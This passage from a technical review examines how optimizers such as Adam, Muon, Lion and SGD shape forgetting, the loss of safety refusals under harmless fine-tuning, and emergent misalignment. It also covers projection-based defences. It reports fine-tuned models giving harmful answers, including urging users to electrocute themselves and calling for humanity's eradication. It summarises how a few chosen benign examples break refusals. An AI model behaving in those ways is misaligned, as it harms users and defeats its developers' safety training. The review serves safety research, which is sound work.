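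The amount of pretraining data also affects how well a model keeps its knowledge. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, trained nearly 600 models of 30 to 600 million parameters and fine-tuned them in about 29,000 runs. Models pretrained with Muon gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting when there was little pretraining data, but models pretrained with AdamW did better when there was more, even though Muon still reached the lower pretraining loss.

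In fine-tuning on mathematics, the reversal came at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter models but at 10 for the 600-million-parameter models. If the reversal point keeps falling as models grow, most large models are well past it. For instance, the largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 375 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 40 per parameter.

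Li and colleagues link the reversal to a ratio, the gap between the correct token's score and the average wrong score divided by the spread of the wrong scores. When the ratio is higher, it takes a larger disturbance to change the prediction. In their language models, Muon had the higher ratio at small data budgets and AdamW at large ones. They also proved a similar trend for the first training step of a simple memory model, but the proof covers gradient descent in place of AdamW.

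### Tokens missing from the new data

The evidence above does not identify which weights are responsible for forgetting. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained English-centred and multilingual models on 40 million tokens of Korean and found that a large share of the forgetting lay in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare or absent in the Korean text.

A language model's last layer has one row of weights, w_t, for each token t in its vocabulary. If the vector h represents the context, token t's score is h · w_t, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gives token t probability p_t, the gradient for its row is (p_t − 1)h when t is the correct next token and p_t h when it is not. Training therefore moves the correct token's row towards h and every other row away from it.

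A token that never appears in the new data receives only the push. The push is tiny because p_t is tiny, but it keeps pointing roughly the same way because different contexts share part of their direction. SGD therefore hardly moves the token's row, but Adam, which enlarges small steady gradients, moves it by nearly the full learning rate at each step. The token's score keeps falling, and the model does worse on old text that contains it.

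For example, suppose one coordinate of the row has a steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸, within the range Han and colleagues observed. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, Adam moves it by 0.83η per step. With ε = 10⁻⁴, Adam moves it by only 0.0005η. Adam's advantage on rare tokens comes from enlarging small gradients, which helps the model learn a rare token when it appears but also degrades the token's row when it doesn't. Input embeddings are largely unaffected, because a token's input row receives a gradient only when the token occurs.

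Han and colleagues tested the mechanism by freezing parts of the model during training. Freezing the output weights with the smallest √v removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five stable settings without reducing learning. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed 0.4% to 12.3% of it.

They then raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone. Across seven stable settings, with models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting. Average learning stayed the same or improved in the main three-seed runs, but when they repeated one setting with six random seeds, two runs learned less and still had most of the forgetting. An eighth model, with 160 million parameters, broke down at its usual learning rate. Raising ε did not help at that rate, but it worked at lower ones.

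The fix has to be applied during training. Editing the damaged rows afterward reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, apparently because other changes in the same rows had already adjusted to compensate for the damage.

The size of the effect depends on the vocabulary of the new data. Raising ε removed 30% to 43% of the forgetting on Korean instructions, but only 6% to 15% on English instructions. Most of the forgetting on the English data came from the body of the network, where slowing the updates can also slow learning. The mechanism therefore matters more when developers adapt a model to a new language than when they fine-tune it on ordinary English chat.

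LoRA usually leaves the output layer frozen, which accounts for much of its protection against forgetting in this setting. When Han and colleagues let that layer train at LoRA's higher learning rate, forgetting rose from 0.12 to 2.82. Raising Adam's ε removed 91% of it.

Every run in the study used AdamW, so although the results show that Adam's normalization causes part of its forgetting, they do not show that AdamW forgets more than SGD overall. The mechanism probably does not explain Muon's extra forgetting, because Geetika et al. and Zhao et al. both kept AdamW for the output layer in their Muon runs.

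### Adam itself, or the change of optimizer?

If Adam's steps are the main problem, SGD should forget less when both learn the new data equally well, whichever optimizer pretrained the model. The experiments of Ashley and colleagues support this view, and optimizer mismatch cannot explain their results because each network used a single optimizer throughout. The unseen-token mechanism could cause the same effect in language models. But Liu and colleagues found the opposite on pretrained models. Their new data was English text and code, where unseen tokens probably mattered less than they do for Korean. SGD also concentrates its changes on the weights with the largest gradients, which causes more forgetting if the old loss curves sharply there, as in the second case of the two-weight example.

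If forgetting comes mainly from a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer should always cause the least forgetting. For AdamW-pretrained models, AdamW did cause less forgetting than Muon in every study here that compared them. The evidence from Muon-pretrained models is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that matching the optimizers helped, but Li and colleagues found that neither optimizer was consistently better, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment AdamW caused slightly less forgetting than Muon.

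Fine-tuning with Muon could increase forgetting in general, and so could fine-tuning with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining. In Zhao and colleagues' figures, switching the fine-tuning optimizer from AdamW to Muon added 0.24 to forgetting on the AdamW-pretrained model and 0.02 on the Muon-pretrained one. These numbers would result if using Muon added 0.13 and changing optimizers added 0.11. The switch to Muon would then add both amounts on the AdamW-pretrained model, but on the Muon-pretrained model it would add 0.13 and remove the 0.11 caused by the mismatch.

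The same separation is not yet possible for SGD, because it would require a capable language model pretrained with SGD and then fine-tuned with both SGD and Adam. For the AdamW-pretrained models that developers use, the better of the two direct comparisons suggests that switching to SGD for fine-tuning would increase forgetting.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

None of these studies measured whether models still refused harmful requests after fine-tuning. The closest they came to measuring safety was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Zhao and colleagues included it in an average of six benchmarks, but only after reinforcement learning, where forgetting was small with either optimizer.

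Loss on pretraining text is a poor measure of whether a model still refuses requests as it was trained to. Developers teach refusals mainly in post-training, so a model could lose them and still predict web pages as well as before. If a developer pretrained a model with Muon and then used AdamW to teach it to refuse, it is also unclear which optimizer would count as matched.

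## Does the theory of why harmless fine-tuning erodes safety hold for Adam?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests that received highly harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that 100 harmless examples were enough to make models that had refused nearly all harmful requests comply with up to 85.7% of them.

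Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that harmless fine-tuning also erodes safety with AdamW, an adaptive optimizer. The most developed theory of this effect assumes gradient flow, so it may not explain the effect under adaptive optimizers.

### The alignment collapse theory

It is puzzling that harmless fine-tuning erodes safety, because safety seems to depend strongly on only a few directions in weight space. A fine-tuning step in a random direction would, on average, have a fraction d/n of its squared length in any d of the n directions. For ten directions in a model with 1.7 billion weights, that is about six billionths. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to explain why the damage happens anyway.

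They define safety loss as the fall in the model's average log-probability for ideal answers to safety-relevant prompts, and assume that the aligned model starts out giving those answers with exactly the right probabilities. The safety loss then has zero gradient at the start, so curvature decides what happens, as it does with forgetting:

safety loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

Here Δθ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix. F is the gradient of an answer's log-probability times its transpose, averaged over safety prompts and the model's answers to them. It is large along directions in which a small change in the weights greatly changes those answers.

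The theory requires three conditions. Nearly all of F's curvature lies along a few directions, which span the safety-sensitive subspace. The fine-tuning gradient g starts out nearly perpendicular to this subspace. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path of training into the subspace.

To see how the path bends, follow gradient flow for a short time t, which corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights start with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, so the weights accelerate by Hg. This gives

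Δθ = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³.

The first term stays almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace, but the second has a part inside it. The third condition requires the part of Hg inside the subspace to have a length of at least γ when weighted by the square root of F. The weighted drift is then at least about γt²/2, and the safety loss, which is half the square of that drift, is at least about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16, so safety could seem intact for a while and then collapse. If g overlapped with the subspace from the start, the drift would grow in proportion to t and the safety loss in proportion to t².

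Springer and colleagues call this degradation inevitable under their conditions, but the proof of the fourth-power law is incomplete because its formula for safety loss omits terms of order t³. These terms are larger than t⁴ when t is small and could cancel the growth.

A counterexample has two weights, x and y, both starting at 0. The safety loss is ½(y − x²)² and the fine-tuning loss is −x − 2xy. At the start, safety is sensitive only to y, the gradient points only along x, and the curvature bends the path towards y with γ = 2, so all three conditions hold. But the path stays very close to the curve y = x², where the safety loss is zero. At t = 0.1, the law gives a safety loss of about 0.00005, and the true value is about 10,000 times smaller. The sensitive direction rotates during this run. An appendix to the paper covers rotation, but only when the curvature effect outweighs it. The theory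 therefore describes one way safety can fail after a harmless start, but the three conditions do not guarantee that failure.

### Redoing the expansion for Adam

Springer and colleagues derive their results only for gradient flow, and the extension to Adam below is not in their paper. Suppose Adam's preconditioner D stays fixed, and leave out momentum, noise and weight decay. The weights now start with velocity −Dg, the gradient changes at the rate −HDg, and the acceleration is DHDg. Therefore

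Δθ = −tDg + (t²/2)DHDg + terms of order t³.

Even if g is perpendicular to the sensitive subspace, Dg may not be. The first term then already enters the subspace, and

safety loss ≈ (t²/2)(Dg)ᵀF(Dg).

The safety loss then grows as t² from the first step, with no help from curvature.

The earlier two-loss example shows how much this can matter. The task gradient is (1, 0.1), and safety has curvature 1 along the perpendicular direction (0.1, −1), the sensitive direction, and none along the gradient. Suppose also that Hg has a component of 1 along the sensitive direction. In lowering the task loss by 0.1, gradient flow drifts about 0.005 in the sensitive direction, which raises the safety loss by 0.000012. Sign steps drift 0.081 and raise it by 0.0033, about 275 times as much.

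The fourth-power argument carries over to a fixed D, with the same gap, if the second condition applies to Dg and the third to DHDg. However, a perpendicular gradient no longer implies that the start of fine-tuning is safe.

Even a gradient nearly perpendicular to the sensitive subspace offers little protection under Adam. If safety depended on a few individual weights, the subspace would line up with the coordinate axes. A weight whose gradient was exactly zero would then stay still under Adam, as it does under SGD, because D is diagonal. But Springer and colleagues require only that the gradient in the subspace be small, and Adam enlarges small, steady gradients.

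However, the size of the t² term is unknown. If Dg points in an essentially random direction relative to the sensitive subspace, the overlap is again about d/n, and the curvature effect could overtake the t² term almost at once. Adam could also reduce the harm when g overlaps with the subspace, by shrinking the coordinates that cause the overlap.

Adam's D also changes during training, which adds a term −(t²/2)Ḋg to the displacement, where Ḋ is the rate of change of D. This term doesn't affect the early t² growth in safety loss, which depends only on the starting D, but it may remove the curvature effect. With pure sign steps, it cancels the curvature term exactly, so the weights move in a straight line until some coordinate of the gradient changes sign, however curved the loss is. With the default β₂ = 0.999, Adam is closer to the sign step at the beginning of a run and closer to a fixed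 D during a few hundred steps in the middle. The curvature effect, which is central to the theory, may therefore matter less under Adam, and first-order drift may matter more.

### Measurements of drift and sensitivity

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests, and another model scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

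| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their gradients | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
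| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on maths problems greatly damaged Qwen's safety but hardly affected Llama's. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was 10⁻⁴ for Qwen and half that for Llama. The appendix lists learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of epochs and LoRA settings, but not the optimizer, which was probably AdamW, the usual default. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only about 25 steps. If the optimizer was AdamW, those steps began in the phase where Adam most resembles sign descent and gradient flow describes it least accurately.

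Springer and colleagues also computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the total change in the weights from fine-tuning, after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. With full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for the dangerous datasets than for the harmless ones, except for the chosen Alpaca examples. With LoRA, it showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Because the score uses the actual change in the weights, it is valid for any optimizer, but it can only be computed after training. Springer and colleagues nevertheless present it as a way to assess risk in advance.

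None of this tests the fourth-power law. That would require measuring safety loss repeatedly during the first steps, along with the initial overlap and γ. Springer and colleagues say the necessary curvature calculations still require too much compute.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, did follow a model, Qwen3-8B, through training. They first fine-tuned copies of it on harmful data to find "danger" directions in weight space. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, another instruction dataset, and measured how far the weights moved along those directions. The weights moved quickly at first, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

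The late collapse resembles Springer and colleagues' account, but the drift doesn't. If curvature caused the drift, it should start slowly and grow as t². Fast early drift looks more like first-order overlap. Adam's rescaling could produce that, but so could a gradient that overlapped from the start. A danger direction is also not the same as F's sensitive subspace. The later slowdown could be due to a declining learning rate.

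Guo and colleagues measured F directly and found partial support for the theory. The direction of highest curvature in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. But safety training had reduced the largest curvatures for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers, so the aligned model was in a flat region. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this curvature rose 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for the science questions. F therefore changes too much during fine-tuning for its initial value to describe the whole run. It is less clear whether the rising curvature causes the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues estimated F from gradients on refusals, which grow as the model becomes less confident in refusing, so the rise could partly be a result of that loss.

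Guo and colleagues also selected training examples by how strongly their gradients conflicted with safety. High-conflict, low-conflict and random examples all did similar damage, so they concluded that gradient conflict isn't necessary for the collapse. Adam may also explain this result, though they did not test it. An example with a harmless gradient can still produce a harmful step, because Adam's step follows Dg, the gradient rescaled separately for each parameter.

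The damage seems to be shallow. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the success rate of harmful requests without retraining, and a few safety examples restored refusals. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly reports that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential regions of weight space instead of erasing it, and uses curvature to restore it.

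### Defences based on projection

If safety depends on a few directions in weight space, an obvious defence is to prevent training from moving the weights along them. A projection defence replaces the gradient g with g − VVᵀg, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the sensitive subspace. The new gradient has no component in that subspace, so with SGD, no step does either.

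Adam breaks this guarantee if it receives the projected gradient, because it rescales the coordinates after the projection. The gradient (1, 0.1) in the example above was already perpendicular to the sensitive direction (0.1, −1), so projecting it changes nothing, and the sign step still moves along (1, 1). Projecting the step instead gives (1.09, 0.11), which is perpendicular to the sensitive direction. The original guarantee concerned the step. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) states the condition for orthogonal gradient descent, an early projection method, as a constraint on any update to the weights.

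*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (Saha and Roy, 2023) reports this problem in a network trained on one Atari game after another. Earlier projection methods had used plain SGD. When Saha and Roy passed projected gradients to Adam, the network forgot old games about as badly as it did with no protection. Projecting Adam's output instead let the network keep its skills across six games.

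Many defences only weaken the gradient in the protected directions, and Adam can cancel that completely. If a method halves a weight's gradient at every step, both m̂ and √v̂ eventually halve, so the weight moves as far as before. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that halving the gradient in protected directions of a 256-million-parameter language model raised the effective learning rate there by a factor of 2.14, close to the predicted 2.

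Their remedy computes m from the weakened gradient but v from the original one. On a sequence of eight kinds of text, the forgetting score was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with ordinary projection and 9.1 with the remedy. When the tasks overlapped heavily, the remedy at a fixed strength did worse than no protection (14.1 against 13.2), and it helped only when its strength adapted to the overlap. A version for SGD with momentum also reduced forgetting, from 11.8 to 10.9. SGD has no v, so part of the benefit must come from something else. The remedy also doesn't make Adam's step exactly perpendicular to the protected directions, because D still acts after the projection.

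Projecting the final step does, and it covers momentum too. With AdamW, the weight decay has to go through the projection as well. But a projected Adam step can raise the task loss. If g = (1, −3) and (0.8, 0.6) is the only safe direction, the projected sign step raises the task loss by 0.2η. A projection that takes D into account avoids this:

Δθ = −η[D − DV(VᵀDV)⁻¹VᵀD]g.

This step is perpendicular to the sensitive subspace and, to first order, never raises the task loss. In the same example, it lowers the task loss by 0.58η.

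Projecting every step also removes the drift that Springer and colleagues describe, because the weights never move within the original subspace. However, the sensitive directions can still change. In the counterexample with x and y, blocking all movement in y keeps the model at y = 0 while x grows, and the safety loss becomes ½t⁴, compared with about ½t⁸ without the projection. A fixed projection can therefore increase the safety loss, and Springer and colleagues are right that a defence has to keep updating the subspace.

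A second problem is unrelated to the optimizer. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* reports that, in experiments on five open models, the directions that amplified safe behaviour also amplified unsafe behaviour. F may still have only a few large directions, but blocking them would then block useful learning too.

A projection defence can still help without the guarantee. Kim and colleagues tested A-GEM with AdamW. A-GEM compares each fine-tuning gradient with a gradient from safety data and removes any conflict. On Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Dolly, it reduced unsafe answers from 15.96% to 0.58%. However, the model's general helpfulness score fell from 4.46 to 3.81 out of 10, and it answered fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The experiment does not show how well the same defence would have worked with SGD, or with the projection applied after Adam.

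Safe LoRA avoids the issue by projecting the LoRA weights themselves onto a safety-aligned subspace (*Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models*, 2024). The projected change lies in that subspace whichever optimizer is used.

Other defences add a safety loss to the fine-tuning loss, which *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes as a common approach. Adam rescales the combined gradient, so the safety term's influence on a weight depends on how large the task gradients for that weight have been. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes this problem for a different penalty, whose effective strength varies between weights and over time. It passes only the task gradient through Adam and applies the penalty in a separate step, much as AdamW does with weight decay.

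### Learning rate, batch size and refusals

Researchers have varied the settings of the optimizer far more often than the optimizer itself. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one pass at several settings and measured the percentage of highly harmful answers:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
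| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4 | 37.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harm at every batch size. Larger batches looked safer up to 64, but a run with batches of 128 takes only an eighth as many steps as one with batches of 16, so the model may have learned less.

Kim and colleagues tried to rule out that explanation by training for more epochs when they lowered the learning rate or enlarged the batch. On Dolly, better settings reduced unsafe answers from 15.96% to 4.62%, while the helpfulness score rose from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, unsafe answers fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, with a small loss of helpfulness. They compared models by helpfulness rather than fine-tuning loss, so this only approximates a matched-loss comparison. The Dolly model trained with better settings also answered fewer harmless but suspicious-looking requests (75%, down from 80%), which suggests it had become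 more cautious overall.

These results are hard to explain with gradient flow, in which only the product of the learning rate and the number of steps matters, so halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps should produce the same model. If slower training preserves more refusals for the same amount of learning, the cause must be something gradient flow leaves out, such as noise or the size of individual steps. Harm also does not keep growing with more training. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful answers 31.8% of the time after one epoch and 23.0% after five.

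Kim and colleagues got even better results by keeping a moving average of the weights during fine-tuning, which holds the model closer to its starting point. With this method, 2.70% of answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on Dolly and 3.08% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. On Dolly, LoRA reduced the unsafe share to 3.72%, and gradient clipping reduced it to 9.62%. Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA and a training method that seeks flat solutions protect refusals in small runs, but that the protection weakened with more data.

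The size of the change therefore seems to matter as well as its direction. When Kim and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to every weight, without any training, refusals disappeared while helpfulness declined only slowly. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, Adam would take 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move a weight that far. Real steps are smaller and partly cancel out. But Adam spreads movement over all the weights much more evenly than SGD does, which may make its changes more like the noise.

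Gentler settings do not always help. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples chosen to damage safety. Harmfulness rose as the learning rate increased above 5 × 10⁻⁵, then levelled off, but it was highest at batch sizes of 10 to 20 rather than at the smallest. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training models on another model's answers, which was meant to make them safer, made them easier to misuse. No learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ improved safety overall, and full fine-tuning did not solve the problem either. The choice of data can also matter more than the settings. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from a third instruction dataset, ORCA, caused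 no unsafe answers.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, observed that researchers had generally not explored how the learning rate and the optimizer affect the loss of safety. The studies above have begun to examine the learning rate, but none of them compares SGD with Adam on refusals at equal fine-tuning loss. Such a comparison could also test the preconditioned theory by starting both optimizers from the same aligned model and measuring how much of g and of Dg lies in the sensitive subspace at the first step. If Dg overlaps with that subspace much more than g does, and refusals fall sooner under Adam, rescaling is a likely cause. If the overlaps are equally small, the cause must be curvature, noise or the size of the change.

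## Does the optimizer change how far misalignment spreads from narrow fine-tuning?

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow flawed task gives harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to that task. This is broader than a loss of refusals, which leads to harm only when someone makes a harmful request. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's answers included telling users to electrocute themselves and calling for the eradication of humanity. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and training that rewarded cheating.

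Most studies score misalignment the way Betley and colleagues did. The fine-tuned model answers a few open questions many times, such as what it would wish for or what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model, the judge, scores each answer out of 100, separately for alignment and coherence. Researchers discard answers that score 50 or less for coherence and count the rest as misaligned if they score below 30 for alignment. Some also discard refusals and answers that consist of code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code.

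### The optimizer sweep

The main evidence comes from a 2026 LessWrong post by Jason, who worked with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney. They fine-tuned Qwen3 with LoRA, testing all 128 combinations of four model sizes, four optimizers (Muon, Adam, Lion and SGD), four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and two batch sizes. The misalignment rate varied sevenfold between optimizers, with Muon preserving alignment best and Lion damaging it most.

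Runs with lower training loss were more misaligned. The optimizers still differed substantially when compared at the same training loss, and the relationship between loss and alignment was different for each optimizer. Learning rate and batch size seemed to affect alignment only by changing the final loss.

SGD's runs stayed far better aligned than the others, which seems to contradict Muon's first place in this ranking, but they also ended with far higher losses. The ranking makes sense if it covers only the optimizers that learned the task well, or if it accounts for loss. Either way, the sweep does not settle how SGD compares with Adam. SGD was the only one of the four without momentum, so even a difference that loss doesn't explain could have come from momentum instead of Adam's rescaling. Jason points out that some settings of Adam reproduce SGD, with or without momentum, so researchers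 could change momentum and rescaling one at a time.

Muon's good result is surprising because in the experiments on forgetting, it usually did more damage than AdamW to models pretrained with AdamW. Both findings can hold, because a model can get worse at predicting web text without becoming malicious. However, the sweep used only LoRA, and Qu and colleagues found that the harm from switching to Muon grows with the strength of the update, so Muon might do worse in full fine-tuning. The sweep also used each optimizer's default configuration and covered only supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had not written itself.

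Jason also reports that the choice of model hardly mattered: across 12 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, all those above one billion parameters had roughly the same misalignment rate. But Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the effect of insecure code, and saw a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size, but very large differences between models trained with the same recipe. Neither study matched the models' training losses, which may explain part of the disagreement. For now, the claim that the optimizer affects misalignment is more secure than the claim that it matters more than the choice of model.

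### Concentrated and spread-out updates

LoRA's change to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. At rank 32, this product has at most 32 nonzero singular values, and their relative sizes (the spectrum) show whether the change lies mainly along a few directions. For example, if there are four nonzero singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first direction holds 97% of the squared size of the change, compared with 25% if all four were equal.

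Muon makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, and the singular values of the finished adapters were nearly equal too. The table summarizes the pattern Jason describes.

| Optimizer | Spectrum of the LoRA change | Misalignment | Effect of a penalty that flattens the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Nearly flat | Lowest of the optimizers that learned the task well | – |
| Adam | Concentrated | Intermediate | Much lower, and none left on insecure code |
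| Lion | Concentrated | Highest | Lower, but still well above Muon's |
| SGD | Most concentrated | Low, but at a much higher training loss | Higher |

The proposed explanation is that changing the weights in very few directions is enough to cause broad misalignment, which earlier experiments had produced with rank-one LoRA adapters. An optimizer that concentrates its weight changes in a few directions may therefore be more likely to produce broad misalignment than one that spreads them out.

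The penalty is the best evidence for this because it changes the spectrum while the optimizer stays the same. For Adam and Lion, it restored much of the lost alignment with almost no increase in training loss. The complete recovery on insecure code is weaker evidence, since that dataset often causes little misalignment to begin with. Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, training on insecure code without any penalty produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the usual eight questions.

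Models trained with Lion stayed far more misaligned than those trained with Muon even with the penalty, so something besides the spectrum matters. The SGD result is a bigger problem for the theory. If a concentrated spectrum causes misalignment, flattening it should have reduced misalignment under SGD, but misalignment increased.

SGD's high loss may explain some of this. Dragutinović and colleagues showed that, in simple networks, gradient flow learns strong components first and weak ones much later. An SGD run that stops early would then have learned only the strongest components, so its spectrum would be concentrated. If the penalty also helped SGD learn more of the task, the extra learning could have raised misalignment. Testing this would require SGD runs that reach the same loss as Adam's. Jason suggests that a low-rank change might be necessary as well as sufficient for emergent misalignment,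 but the SGD result is a reason to doubt that.

### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice on medical questions alone, so it is not obvious why it becomes harmful elsewhere. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and co-authors investigated this in a 2025 research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

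Mixing in good advice from other fields did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, and it hardly learned the bad advice when the share was much smaller. Penalizing any change in the model's answers outside medicine did work. The penalty used KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

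Soligo, Turner and co-authors then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

- They rescaled each learned change to a range of sizes. The general solution reached a lower training loss, and did so with a smaller change in the weights.
- They added noise to the learned weights. The narrow solution's loss rose faster.
- They removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and kept training. The model became broadly misaligned.

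The general solution has a lower loss even on purely medical data. Commenters on the post suggested that this is because a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and rare mistakes add a lot to its loss. Suppose a narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 99% of medical questions but 0.001 on the 1% it fails to recognize as medical. Its average loss is 0.17. A general model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.87 has a loss of 0.14, although the average probability it gives the bad answer is lower.

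These results complicate the spectral explanation. The researchers also trained a narrow model by changing a single direction, so changing only a few directions does not necessarily cause broad misalignment. The optimizer may instead affect how far misalignment spreads by making one solution easier to reach than another.

How far misalignment spreads could depend on how each optimizer measures the size of a weight change. SGD uses Euclidean length, so a change with 16 singular values of 1 is the same size as a change with one singular value of 4. Muon uses the largest singular value, which makes the second change four times larger. If the general solution is concentrated in a few singular values, its advantage in size might shrink or disappear under Muon. Nobody has tested this argument, and it is only approximate for LoRA, where the optimizer acts on the two thin matrices separately and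 not on their product.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly moves models in one shared direction. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked four models' internal activations along seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A single axis explained 78.6% of the variation between runs. It stayed nearly the same for LoRA ranks from 4 to 128, and adding full fine-tuning runs turned it by only 8.5 degrees. But in two of the four models, harmless training on school mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice did, though less far. The shared direction may therefore partly reflect fine-tuning in general.

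### Early stopping and learning-rate schedules

If misalignment grows as the loss falls, stopping earlier should reduce it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by saving checkpoints while training models on insecure code. For each model that became misaligned, they looked for the last checkpoint at which it was not significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code.

All seven affected runs had such a checkpoint, between steps 8 and 36 of 40. By then the models had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill on average, and at least 90% in five of the runs. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the model had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 with its alignment intact, and its alignment fell sharply afterward.

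Early stopping did not work as well for bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the training progress, and none could keep 90% of the task performance while avoiding misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that bad medical advice is too close to the harms their benchmark measures. Developers also can't assume that an early checkpoint is safe because it passes an ordinary test. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

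OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment used a learning rate of 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the alignment gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions shrank by 76.5%. This single run at one reduced rate does not show that small steps are safer in themselves, because a slower run may also end at a higher loss.

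Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for that kind of benefit in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using 29 learning-rate schedules, which set how the learning rate changes during a run. Some schedules lowered it smoothly, some restarted it at a high value, and others moved it up and down in cycles.

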